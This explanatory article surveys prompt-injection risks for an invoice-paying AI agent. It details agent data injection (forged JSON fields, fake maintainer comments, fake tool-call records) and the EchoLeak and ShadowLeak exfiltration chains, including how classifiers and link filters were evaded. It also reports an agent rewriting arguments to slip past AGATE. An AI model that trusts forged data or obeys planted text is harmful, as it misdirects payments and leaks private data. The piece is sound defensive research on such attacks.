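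A signed invoice can also display one account number while its extracted text contains another. If the mismatch existed when the supplier signed, the signature covers both numbers and is valid. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces this problem to PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack in which online services extracted different content from what people saw. It also notes that programs can interpret the same PDF differently. The clerk who approved the page may therefore never have seen the text that the agent receives.

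*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) recommends enforcing consistency when software extracts text from a PDF. Comparing that text with the rendered page would expose the two account numbers, but somebody would still have to ask the supplier which is right.

### When the signature is missing

Most of the buyer's suppliers may never sign anything. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) states that most certificates (documents issued by an organisation, not cryptographic certificates) exchanged today are unsigned. The more often genuine invoices are signed, the more strongly a missing signature suggests forgery. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 invoices are forged, and that no forger can produce the supplier's signature. The signing rates below are invented.

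| Share of genuine invoices with a signature | Genuine invoices without one | Forged invoices without one | Forged share of unsigned invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,310 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 200 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

Suppose 2% of invoices are forged and none of the forgeries are signed. If only 5% of genuine invoices are signed, a missing signature raises the chance of forgery to just 2.1%. If 99% of genuine invoices are signed, an unsigned invoice is more likely to be forged than genuine.

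*TrustPaper* checks an unsigned PDF by comparing it with genuine documents from its supposed issuer and looking for unexpected differences. This is likely to detect a careless forgery more often than a genuine invoice in which a thief has changed only the account number.

A thief can remove the signature from a genuine invoice before altering it, so the altered file won't show that a signature is missing. The buyer needs to note in its supplier records which suppliers always sign. It should also check whether their signatures normally reach the agent intact, because scanning a printed invoice or rebuilding the PDF also removes genuine signatures.

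## How an agent can mistake who wrote a text

A signature or a DMARC result helps only if the agent still connects it with the right text when it acts. Suppose the buyer's mail server correctly finds that an email came from thief.example. The agent's email tool puts that address in the sender field, next to the subject and the body, and passes everything to the model as one piece of text. An ordinary mail program reads the sender only from its field, but a language model has to infer from punctuation and layout where each field ends. If the body looks like the end of one email and the start of another, the model may read it as two emails and rely on the second as coming from the supplier's billing department, although no server checked that sender.

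In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described this attack and named it agent data injection. They classify it as a form of indirect prompt injection, although the attacker's text does not have to contain instructions.

### Two ways to misread the same text

Everything in the model's context is either an instruction, *I*, or data, *D*. Choi and colleagues divide the data by who controls it, as they do the fields of an email. Trusted data, *D_T*, comes from the tools and the agent, and includes field names, the record of earlier tool calls, and the sender's address. Untrusted data, *D_U*, is whatever an outsider can write. "Trusted" describes the field, not the person, so even a malicious sender's address, such as thief.example, is trusted data.

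The attacker can add text, *D_A*, only to the untrusted part, which gives *D_U* ‖ *D_A*. In an ordinary attack, which the paper calls instruction injection, the model produces almost the same output as if that text were part of its instructions:

LLM(*I*, (*D_T*, *D_U* ‖ *D_A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D_A*, (*D_T*, *D_U*))

In agent data injection, it produces almost the same output as if the text were part of the trusted data:

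LLM(*I*, (*D_T*, *D_U* ‖ *D_A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D_T* ‖ *D_A*, *D_U*))

In the second case, the instructions stay the same, so the agent continues with the user's task. An agent asked to pay the supplier's invoices still tries to pay them, but it takes the account number from a message the supplier never sent. A defence that looks for departures from the user's request therefore doesn't detect the attack.

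The attack works because models don't apply punctuation rules strictly. Many tools return their results in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks, colons and braces to separate fields. When the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a special character in front of it so that any program following the rules of JSON treats the mark as ordinary text. Models often treat it as a real boundary anyway. They can also mistake other characters for boundaries. Choi and colleagues tested five kinds of false JSON punctuation on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some of which looked nothing like the real marks, and the attack succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Whether the fake record was complete mattered more than which punctuation it used. Across six models, complete records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time and incomplete ones 11.8% to 20.0%.

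### How often models fall for it

The first tests used models without tools. Of the 157 cases, 112 used JSON records of emails, calendar events, shared files, paper reviews, and discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other 45 used web pages. The model answered a simple question, such as who had sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the answer included the attacker's data.

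| Model | Attacks that succeeded on JSON | Attacks that succeeded on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

On the web pages, the attacker's text described a fake button with the same identifier as a real one. Web agents do not alter punctuation in page text, so the attacker could use the real characters. When the attacker used substitute characters instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%.

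Choi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 tools and ran it on 96 AgentDojo tasks. They compared AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections with 108 new attacks that forged data. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7% with any of the defences below.

| Defence | What it does | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
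| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has one model choose actions and another read untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also labels data and restricts its use | 23.1% |
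| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 forgeries, which look like ordinary records. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the forgeries and referred 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

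The comparison makes the defences against instruction injection look somewhat better than they are, because it compares a new attack with a published set of injections that GPT-5.2 already resisted almost completely without any defence. Nasr and colleagues got much higher success rates when they adapted their injections to each defence. But the forged-data results do not depend on that comparison. About half the forged-data attacks worked on an agent that rarely obeyed a planted instruction.

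### The false maintainer

Programmers often discuss a bug in a public GitHub thread, where anyone can comment. A careful developer might tell a coding agent to apply only the fix recommended by a maintainer, someone in charge of the project. The agent's tool returns each comment with its author's name and role, and agents generally refuse to run a command posted by an ordinary user.

To get around this, Choi and colleagues posted a comment containing text that looked to the model like a separate comment from a maintainer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated the text as the maintainer's and ran the command it recommended. A stranger could use this method to run programs on the developer's computer.

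All three agents ask for approval before running a command, but the model had already misread the thread when it wrote the explanation for the user. Claude Code described the command as installing a package suggested by the maintainer, which is what the developer had asked for. The developer could have noticed the fraud only by opening the thread and checking who wrote the comment. An accounts agent might similarly ask an employee to approve a payment "to the new account confirmed by the supplier's billing department". Approval is a useful check only if ordinary software, not the model, fills in the sender's address and the account number on record.

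The same method can forge a record of the agent's own earlier actions. In another test, someone proposed a malicious change to a project's code and included in the description a fake record of the agent inspecting it. The fake record showed harmless code, and the agents moved to merge the change without reading it. An attacker could try the same thing in a PDF invoice by including a fake supplier lookup that shows the new account already on file.

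Choi and colleagues also forged the senders of emails that ChatGPT and Claude could read through mailbox access. When asked who had sent a message, both assistants named the false sender. These were demonstrations on real products, and the paper gives no success rates.

### Fixes and later tests

An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. If the software runs on the user's machine, the attacker can read the code or watch the program's output. If the format exists only on a company's servers, the attacker has to get the model to reveal it. Woohyuk Choi, the lead researcher, told The Hacker News that this had worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026). A company's small models tend to use the same format as its large ones and reveal it more easily.

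The team reported the attacks to the vendors in January 2026, according to *Agent Data Injection* by the Vietnamese IT services company FPT IS. Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. There were no public reports of criminals using it.

The six models in the tests date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones might do better. The only later test with a published result comes from the same group and covers only the attack on web agents, in which a fake product review makes the agent press "Buy Now" when it is trying to expand a review. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack still worked on Claude for Chrome with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and FPT IS adds that it worked with Claude Sonnet 5. In the run that FPT IS describes, the model recognised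 the trick and refused to click further, but it had already placed the order.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports better results from a different test. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in the company's Cowork software. But Anthropic first developed that test for the Claude in Chrome pilot, before Choi and colleagues published their paper. The result is therefore good evidence about the attacks in that test, and applies to forged metadata only if some of them used it.

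### Random names and stripped punctuation

One defence adds six random characters to the end of every field name each time the agent runs, and tells the model to trust only names with that ending. An attacker has to write the email before the software picks the characters, so they cannot copy the field names. If the software picks from 26 letters and 10 digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible endings.

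Choi and colleagues tested this defence against three kinds of attacker. The first used the ordinary field names with no ending. The second added a wrong ending, which tests whether the model compares the characters or accepts any name that looks random. The third used the right ending, which shows what protection remains if the characters leak. On web pages, the defence randomised the identifiers of buttons instead of field names.

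| Attacker | Success on JSON, across six models | Success on web pages, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| No defence in place | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100.0% |
| Adds no ending | 0.0–3.0% | 0.0% |
| Adds a wrong ending | 0.0–1.5% | 0.0% |
| Adds the right ending | 0.0–3.0% | 60.0–100.0% |

On web pages, the protection depends entirely on keeping the identifiers secret. OpenAI's Atlas browser uses random identifiers, and the "Buy Now" attack failed against it. On JSON, even the right ending barely helped the attacker, and the paper does not explain why. The extra warning to the model may have made it more careful in general, in which case the random characters account for only part of the protection.

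The defence reduces GPT-5.2's performance only slightly. On harmless JSON cases, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by about seven percentage points. In the agent tests, GPT-5.2 completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks with random names and 86.5% without them.

28.7% of the attacks on the agent still succeeded. Most of these added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a history it had to total. The agent added up everything without checking the field names. An agent that totals a supplier's unpaid invoices could make the same mistake. Random names also need a format with fields, so they cannot mark boundaries inside the plain text of a PDF.

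Another defence, sanitisation, removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. It has to remove a wide range of characters because so many can serve as false punctuation. This cut the attack's success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages, but it damaged links, file paths and other legitimate text. Accuracy on harmless cases fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON, and from at least 97.8% to 67–81% on web pages. Such damage is a serious drawback for invoices, because a reference number with a missing character may not match anything in the company's records.

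The remaining option is to record the sender's identity outside the text. A trust label, kept by software outside the model, records where a piece of data came from. If the software has recorded that a message came from thief.example, nothing in the message can change that record, and the payment tool can check it regardless of what the model has concluded.

The label also has to stay attached to every value the model takes from the message. CaMeL's normal version failed partly because a bug dropped the label when a model extracted a value from a tool's output. The strict version stopped all 108 attacks, but because of its rules on using labelled data, the agent could complete only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

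### Marking the origin of each token

Trust labels outside the model can block an action, but the model still reads all its input in the same way. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) change the model so that it receives each token's origin along with the token. They call the result a provenance-aware transformer, after the transformer design most language models use.

The application gives each token a number from 0 to 3. The operator's instructions get 0, the model's own earlier output gets 1, the user's input and other permitted material get 2, and untrusted outside material gets 3. An attacker cannot type these numbers into a document, because they are not part of the text. The model uses them in two places.

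The first is the input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, *E_tok*, and the new design adds a second list, *E_org*, that depends only on the token's origin *r*:

*x_i* = *E_tok*[*t_i*] + *α* · *E_org*[*r_i*]

Training sets both the second list and its strength, *α*.

The other is attention, the calculation that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. For the current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the model computes a score, to which the new design adds a term *B* that depends on the two origins:

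*a_ij* = (*q_i* · *k_j*) / √*d_k* + *B*[*r_i*, *r_j*]

*q_i* and *k_j* are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and *d_k* is the length of each list. At the start of the main security training, *B* is a large negative number when the model's own output or the user's text draws on untrusted material, and zero otherwise. The model turns scores into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% share. If one of them is untrusted and *B* lowers its score by 5, its share falls to 0.7%.

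Zhang and colleagues adapted four small open models, with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model first on about 105,000 general examples, so that it could still do ordinary tasks with the new parts in place, and then on about 60,000 examples that taught it to ignore untrusted instructions. On test cases built the same way as the second set, injections succeeded 32.5% to 49.1% of the time against the original models and 0.5% to 0.7% of the time against the adapted ones.

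The same security training without the new parts did about as well on those cases but worse on unfamiliar ones. On three other sets of attacks, models trained without the new parts let through up to 17.8%, while the provenance-aware models let through no more than 0.05%. Most of the protection comes from *B*. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, injections succeeded 72.0% of the time, more than twice as often as against the original model. With *B* intact, two attacks that used full access to the model's internal numbers succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about half the time on the undefended model.

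Claude Sonnet 5 judged the quality of ordinary answers. After a correction for length, it preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's about half the time or more for three of the four models, but only 42.7% of the time for Mistral-7B. Mistral did even worse when trained without the new parts, at 28.0%, so the new design may not be the cause of the lower quality.

The main difficulty for an accounts agent is that the model suppresses everything with origin 3, including facts. The agent needs the amount and invoice number to process an invoice, but if the application marks the PDF as untrusted, the model largely ignores them along with any hidden instruction. Marking the PDF as permitted lets the hidden instruction through as well.

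The training data avoided this dilemma because the document had origin 2 and only the planted instruction had origin 3. A real application has no label marking the sentence an attacker planted, and if it did, it could delete that sentence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate material, and suggest dividing origins more finely or combining milder suppression with a detector.

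They also tested planted instructions, not forged metadata. The design might work better against forged metadata in one respect, because an email tool can identify exactly where the real sender field ends. It could mark that field as permitted and the body as untrusted, so a false sender in the body would be marked untrusted too. But this would need testing, and the agent would still need some way to read the body. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface cannot make such changes itself.

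### When one agent passes text to another

Some companies have one agent read the mail and another make the payments. The payment agent may never see the invoice, only a message from the first agent that the supplier has a new account. If that message carries a trust label, an agent under an attacker's influence can remove or replace the label.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, propose a way to prevent this, which they call decode-time provenance binding. They designed it for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their example is an email with a company logo in the signature. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the image's pixels or metadata, where a text scanner cannot see it, and the instruction becomes text only when a tool decodes the image. The defence works as follows:

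1. The company lists its decoding tools, such as optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. It also lists its critical tools, such as payment.
2. When a decoding tool returns a result, software between the agents and the tools labels the result untrusted. Any tool result that depends on it gets the same label.
3. The software signs the record with a message authentication code, using a key that no agent has. It stores the record in a ledger that no agent can edit, and gives the agent a reference to it.
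4. When an agent calls a critical tool, the software looks up in the ledger everything that the call's inputs depend on and recomputes the codes. It also checks whether any untrusted result has entered that agent's context. If it finds one, or if a code is wrong, it blocks the call.

The codes and the ledger protect against different kinds of dishonest relay. An agent might present a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated tool call and leave out the decoded text that prompted the payment. The code on that label is valid, so only the ledger can reveal the omission. An agent might also forge a "trusted" label and send it to a system that cannot see the ledger, where only the code can expose the forgery. Yocam and colleagues confirmed this by switching off each part in turn.

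| Version of the defence | Agent presents an unrelated genuine label | Agent sends a forged label to a system without the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without codes | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Without the ledger | Succeeds | Blocked |

When the agents relayed labels honestly, the labels were still valid after ten handoffs. If an agent changed the text, altered the label or removed the code, the software blocked the critical call.

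In the main test, 24 hidden instructions, disguised in various ways, all led an undefended system to leak secrets. A keyword scanner and a pattern matcher each missed 15 of them. The new defence blocked all 24, but so did a simpler tracker without codes or a protected ledger, so the full design has an advantage only when an agent tampers with the labels. Creating and checking a code took about 0.017 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a typical decoding call.

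Yocam and colleagues also tried three legitimate tasks, including an authorised payment that used an invoice number read by OCR. The software blocked the payment because OCR is a decoding tool. It allowed the payment once an authorised person or policy had marked the invoice number as trusted, a step the system logs. If an invoice listed a new bank account, somebody would still have to call the supplier before marking the account as trusted.

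The tests were small, with one logo and one model of half a billion parameters, but the decision to block does not depend on the model. The list of tools whose output is marked untrusted matters more. When the researchers left a decoder off this list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. Ordinary text from an email reader or a PDF extractor also counts as trusted unless the company lists those tools, so a system that listed only image decoders would not block a forged sender in the body of an email. The untrusted label is also lost if one agent passes information to another through a channel the software does not monitor.

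Even with complete lists, the defence restricts what agents do but not what they write. If an employee relies on an agent's distorted summary when deciding whether to mark an account number as trusted, the thief can still get paid.

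## Which processing is safe when the sender stays unverified

An agent often has to process a file before anyone can authenticate the sender. The supplier may not use digital signatures or publish a DMARC record, and its office may be closed until Monday. The company can still let the agent work on the invoice, provided it limits the harm each action could do if the sender is an impostor. The table lists seven actions, roughly from least to most consequential.

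| Action | What can go wrong | Restriction | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the file | A malformed PDF takes over the parser | Run the parser in isolation, without network access | The parser crashes or returns the wrong text |
| Extract fixed fields | Hidden text changes a value or redirects the agent | Use a model without tools, and accept only fixed formats | A false value in the right format |
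| Summarise for a person | The summary misleads, or carries private data to an outsider | Give the model only this document, and display plain text | The reader believes a false summary |
| Store in memory | A false value or an instruction affects a later task | Store the trust label with the value | The same as for any later action that uses the value |
| Send a message | Private data leaves the company, or a colleague receives a malicious link | Take recipients from a trusted source, and send only what they may read | The recipient trusts false content because a colleague's agent sent it |
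| Change a record | Later payments go to a false account | Require a trusted value or a person's approval | The person approves a false value |
| Pay | The money goes to a thief | Take the account from the supplier record, and cap the amount | The record itself is wrong |

The order of the last two is debatable. A false record can misdirect many payments, but staff can correct it before the next payment. A bank, however, may be unable to recover money it has already sent.

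### Parsing and extracting fields

Isolation limits what a malicious file can do if it takes over the program that opens it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a temporary container for running an agent's tools. It has no network access, a read-only file system, no administrator rights and a time limit, and it exchanges only structured text with the rest of the system. A PDF that exploits a parser bug there has no network connection for sending data out and no company files to overwrite. But the container doesn't screen the words in the PDF, so the extracted text is as untrusted as the file.

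The agent can extract the amount and account number from that text with a language model that cannot call tools and whose output has to fit a fixed format. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this a quarantined model. For an invoice, the format might allow a number for the amount, one of three currency codes, a date, and an account number of the right length. The quarantined model cannot follow a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, because it has no email tool, and it cannot pass the instruction on, because the format has no field for it. Adding a free-text "notes" field would let the instruction through. A hidden instruction can still make the model put a thief's account number in the account field, where it looks like any other account number.

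### EchoLeak and the risk of a summary

Summarising seems harmless because the model only writes text for a person to read. EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that it can also leak data. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary email and worked roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The wording got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier.
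2. Copilot read the email together with other company data that the employee had access to, and followed the instructions.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained some of that data. Copilot normally removed outside links, but the attacker used a way of writing them that the filter missed.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, so the employee did not have to click on anything.
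5. The software could load images only from approved domains. The attacker used an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetched other web addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a Gmail account and the web. Hidden text in an email made the tool find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing data from them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every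 time in repeated controlled tests.

Both attacks needed private data in the same context as the malicious email, and a way for the assistant's output to reach an outside server. A summariser that receives only the invoice and displays plain text provides neither, so it cannot leak other documents, such as a contract. Its summary can still be false.

### Memory and messages

Storing a document postpones the harm. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice from Acme. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent saved the details as ordinary notes, nothing distinguishes the attacker's account number from one that the user typed. So the agent has to save the trust label with the details, and the model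 that plans Tuesday's work should see only a description such as "details of the Acme invoice".

A message can do harm through its recipient or its content. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the news and email the summary to a colleague, Alice. The agent finds a false article with phishing links and includes them in the email. Checking the recipient would not stop this email, because the user did ask to send it to Alice. The software also has to track that the text came from a stranger's web page.

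### Calculating a label

In data flow tracking, the software gives every value a trust label when it enters the system, and calculates a new label for everything computed from it. Suppose there are two levels, untrusted (0) and trusted (1), and write *I(x)* for the label of *x*. A value *z* computed from *x₁*, …, *xₙ* gets the label

*I(z)* = min[*I(x₁)*, …, *I(xₙ)*].

An output is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input. When a language model produces *z*, its inputs include everything in its context, because any of it may have influenced the output. Each tool also sets a required level for its arguments, and the software allows a call only if

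*I*(argument) ≥ required level

for every argument the requirement covers.

Suppose the staff member's request, the supplier record and the purchase order are trusted, but the PDF is not. The payment tool requires a trusted amount and account, while the display tool accepts trusted or untrusted data.

| Proposed action | Label of the amount | Label of the account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the new account number to an employee | | 0 | Allowed |
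| Pay the PDF's amount into the PDF's account | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Pay the PDF's amount into the account on record | 0 | 1 | Blocked |
| Pay the purchase order's amount into the account on record | 1 | 1 | Allowed |

The agent may show the new account number but may not send money to it. Copying the number into a spreadsheet or asking a model to reformat it doesn't make it trusted, because the result still depends on an untrusted input. The rule also prevents the agent from paying the PDF's amount into the old account. If the company finds that too strict, it can accept an untrusted amount up to some limit and still require a trusted account. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its invoice example, where the amount may come from the invoice but the recipient must come from the user.

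A document can also influence a payment by prompting the agent to make it. Suppose the PDF is marked "final notice, pay today" and the agent pays at once, taking the amount and account from the company's records. Both arguments are trusted, even though the PDF caused the payment. A complete system therefore also labels the decision to call the tool, based on everything the decision depended on.

A separate label can protect private data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), this label lists who may read a value, and only people who may read every input may read the output. If the accounts and legal departments may read a contract, and accounts and the supplier may read an email, only accounts may read an answer based on both, so the agent cannot send it to the supplier. The same rule could have stopped EchoLeak if the software had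 treated loading an image as sending a message to whoever ran the image's server.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity

If one model reads everything and chooses every action, a single email from an unverified sender makes all its later decisions untrusted. Three designs from 2025 avoid this by separating the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text.

Girrens and Wang explain that in CaMeL, the first model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives. For the invoice, the program might find the email, have a second model extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and call the payment tool. Text in the PDF cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never reads the PDF. The text can still supply a false value, so each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has rules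 that check this record. The protection depends on how good those rules are. In the tests of forged metadata described earlier, only CaMeL's strictest version stopped every attack, and it failed most ordinary tasks.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the first model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. It can also open the variable, but this makes the model's context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks later actions that require a trusted decision.

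Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. With suitable rules in force, none of the benchmark's injections succeeded. Without them, practical attacks remained possible, so hiding the text was not enough protection on its own. With the rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding and revealing data reduced task completion by 6.3% when the rules were off. Kolluri and colleagues put the total reduction in task completion from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

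Prompt Flow Integrity, by Kim and colleagues, also replaces untrusted text with placeholders such as #DATA0. A trusted agent works with the placeholders and can use all of the user's tools. A second agent reads the text itself and can use only harmless tools, such as a calculator. When the trusted agent tries to use a placeholder in an action that the second agent could not take, the software stops and asks the user. The alert gives the value, its source and the proposed use. By default, even showing the user an untrusted value triggers an alert.

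Kim and colleagues extended AgentDojo with attacks that supply false data without giving an instruction. With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded on 81% of the 97 tasks. Prompt Flow Integrity reduced the success rate to zero, but Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a defeated attack because the user might refuse. Users who approve everything would get much less protection. The agent completed 62% of the tasks with the defence, compared with 81% without it. Most of the failures examined across four models occurred because the model misused the placeholders or asked the second agent badly formed questions. The tested models date from 2024, and better models may make fewer such mistakes.

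### SPA, AGATE and PROVISO

Girrens and Wang's SPA extends the CaMeL approach to agents that remember earlier requests. Its planning model writes one complete plan per request, in a language with only six kinds of step. Before anything runs, a checker follows the labels through the whole plan and rejects it if any step breaks a rule. The model can't revise a rejected plan, so neither an attacker's text nor the checker's output can influence a second attempt. Stored results keep their labels, which solves the Acme invoice problem.

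The test ran GPT-5.4 nano on the 97 AgentDojo tasks and on a version that splits each task into two to five successive requests. Each configuration faced 949 attacks.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, labels off | Attacks that succeeded, labels on | Tasks completed, labels off | Tasks completed, labels on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Successive requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

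Adding the labels cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a handful of attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all of them. This comparison somewhat understates the labels' value, since the attacks were planted instructions, which a fixed plan ignores, while labels matter most when a document supplies a false value. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks hardly tested delayed effects like the one in the Acme example.

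*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before the agent makes it. It checks who authorised an action separately from where the action's data came from. An approval covers only the exact tool and arguments that the person saw, and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If someone approves a payment and the agent then changes the account number, it needs a new approval. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has already approved something does not count as approval. AGATE also holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until a person accepts them.

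AGATE traces data by comparing the text in a tool call with fragments of text that the agent has read. Existing agent software can use this method without carrying labels through every computation, but the method fails when the text changes. In one test, a memory file contained a false claim that the user had approved permanently deleting some emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because the arguments matched the untrusted file. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and AGATE allowed a later call to the simulated deletion tool. Under the minimum rule, the rewritten arguments would have remained untrusted.

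Matching also blocks legitimate actions. AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals came from legitimate reuse of a file's content, much like copying an invoice's reference number into a reply, and two came from files that merely shared a name. The paper does not report how many tasks failed because of these refusals.

The evidence that AGATE stops attacks is weak. It was tested in 12 scenarios with business tools such as refunds and messaging. Agents made the tool call the attack targeted in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record its findings. On a platform where AGATE could block calls, they made the targeted call in two scenarios, one involving the email deletion and the other a legitimate message. But the platforms also differed in other ways, including the instructions that reached the model, so the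 difference in results does not measure AGATE's effect.

PROVISO replaces fixed rules with a trained model. The model receives the agent's proposed action, an alternative (either a refusal or another way of doing the task), and the material the decision is based on, marked as trusted or external. It predicts which action will turn out better. Yan and colleagues also count the harm a refusal can do, such as leaving a genuine invoice unpaid.

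On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each task under two existing defences, in separate copies of the simulated environment, and PROVISO chose between the two complete attempts. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 2,516 episodes (0.28%), and the agent completed 85 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The more secure of the two existing defences allowed 5 attacks and completed 82 tasks, so the improvement in completed tasks was small. There is no figure for an undefended agent, so the number of tasks lost by using a defence is unknown.

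In a separate test of payments, the user authorised an invoice, and in a quarter of the cases the ledger and payment note that the agent read disagreed with it. PROVISO chose a fully correct transfer 88% of the time and an unsafe one 0.37% of the time, or in about 15 of 4,096 cases. A fixed rule about the payee would prevent even these errors if the labels were right. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool PROVISO, and attackers who adapted to earlier trained detectors defeated most of them.

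### The cost of writing rules

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted and what each tool requires. Girrens and Wang warn that a mistake in these decisions can block safe work or let an unsafe action through. A company with hundreds of tools might have to make a great many of them, and employees who add a tool in a hurry may mark everything it returns as trusted. Instead of hand-written rules, PROVISO needs examples with known outcomes from each setting where a company uses it, and collecting these also takes a lot of work.

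Kolluri and colleagues argue that two general rules cover most practical cases. One requires a trusted decision and trusted arguments for any consequential action. The other allows data to go only to people who may read it. An accounts agent has few consequential tools, so its rules can be short. The company mostly has to specify that payment accounts come from the supplier record and that no outside document can change that record by itself. This work seems reasonable for an agent that can move money, though perhaps not for one that only sorts mail.

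### Labels that block ordinary work

Good evidence supports the objection that labels spread until the agent can do little. In SPA's single-request test, the checker rejected about 53% of plans. Suppose the accounts agent plans to pay the purchase order's amount into the account on record, but only if the invoice shows the same amount. The comparison makes the payment safer, but it uses the PDF, so SPA treats everything that depends on the result as untrusted and rejects the plan.

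A company can reduce the problem by setting requirements for individual arguments or by having a person mark a value as trusted after checking it. Kolluri and colleagues call the second method endorsement. In their example, an email contains ten tasks that each require a trusted decision, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, uses the rules to plan its work and avoid unnecessary questions. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of questions by a factor of up to 1.9.

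They also dispute how earlier studies measured the loss. Those studies compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected agent that acted as if a person had approved everything. Real products already ask before many actions, and labels let the software skip the question when an action clearly complies with the rules. The 30% figure therefore overstates the loss for a company with staff available to answer approval requests. But their own test assumed that a person would approve every harmless request, and did not measure how people respond to harmful ones.

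Endorsing single values from a document, such as an invoice amount, and leaving the rest untrusted is safer than endorsing the whole document. A person who reads an invoice on the screen and marks the PDF as trusted also endorses any hidden sentence in it, and the agent may then follow that sentence.

### People who act on a false summary

Even if the system blocks every forbidden call, an employee can still believe a false summary and update the supplier record by hand. The software then treats the new number as trusted because an authorised employee entered it.

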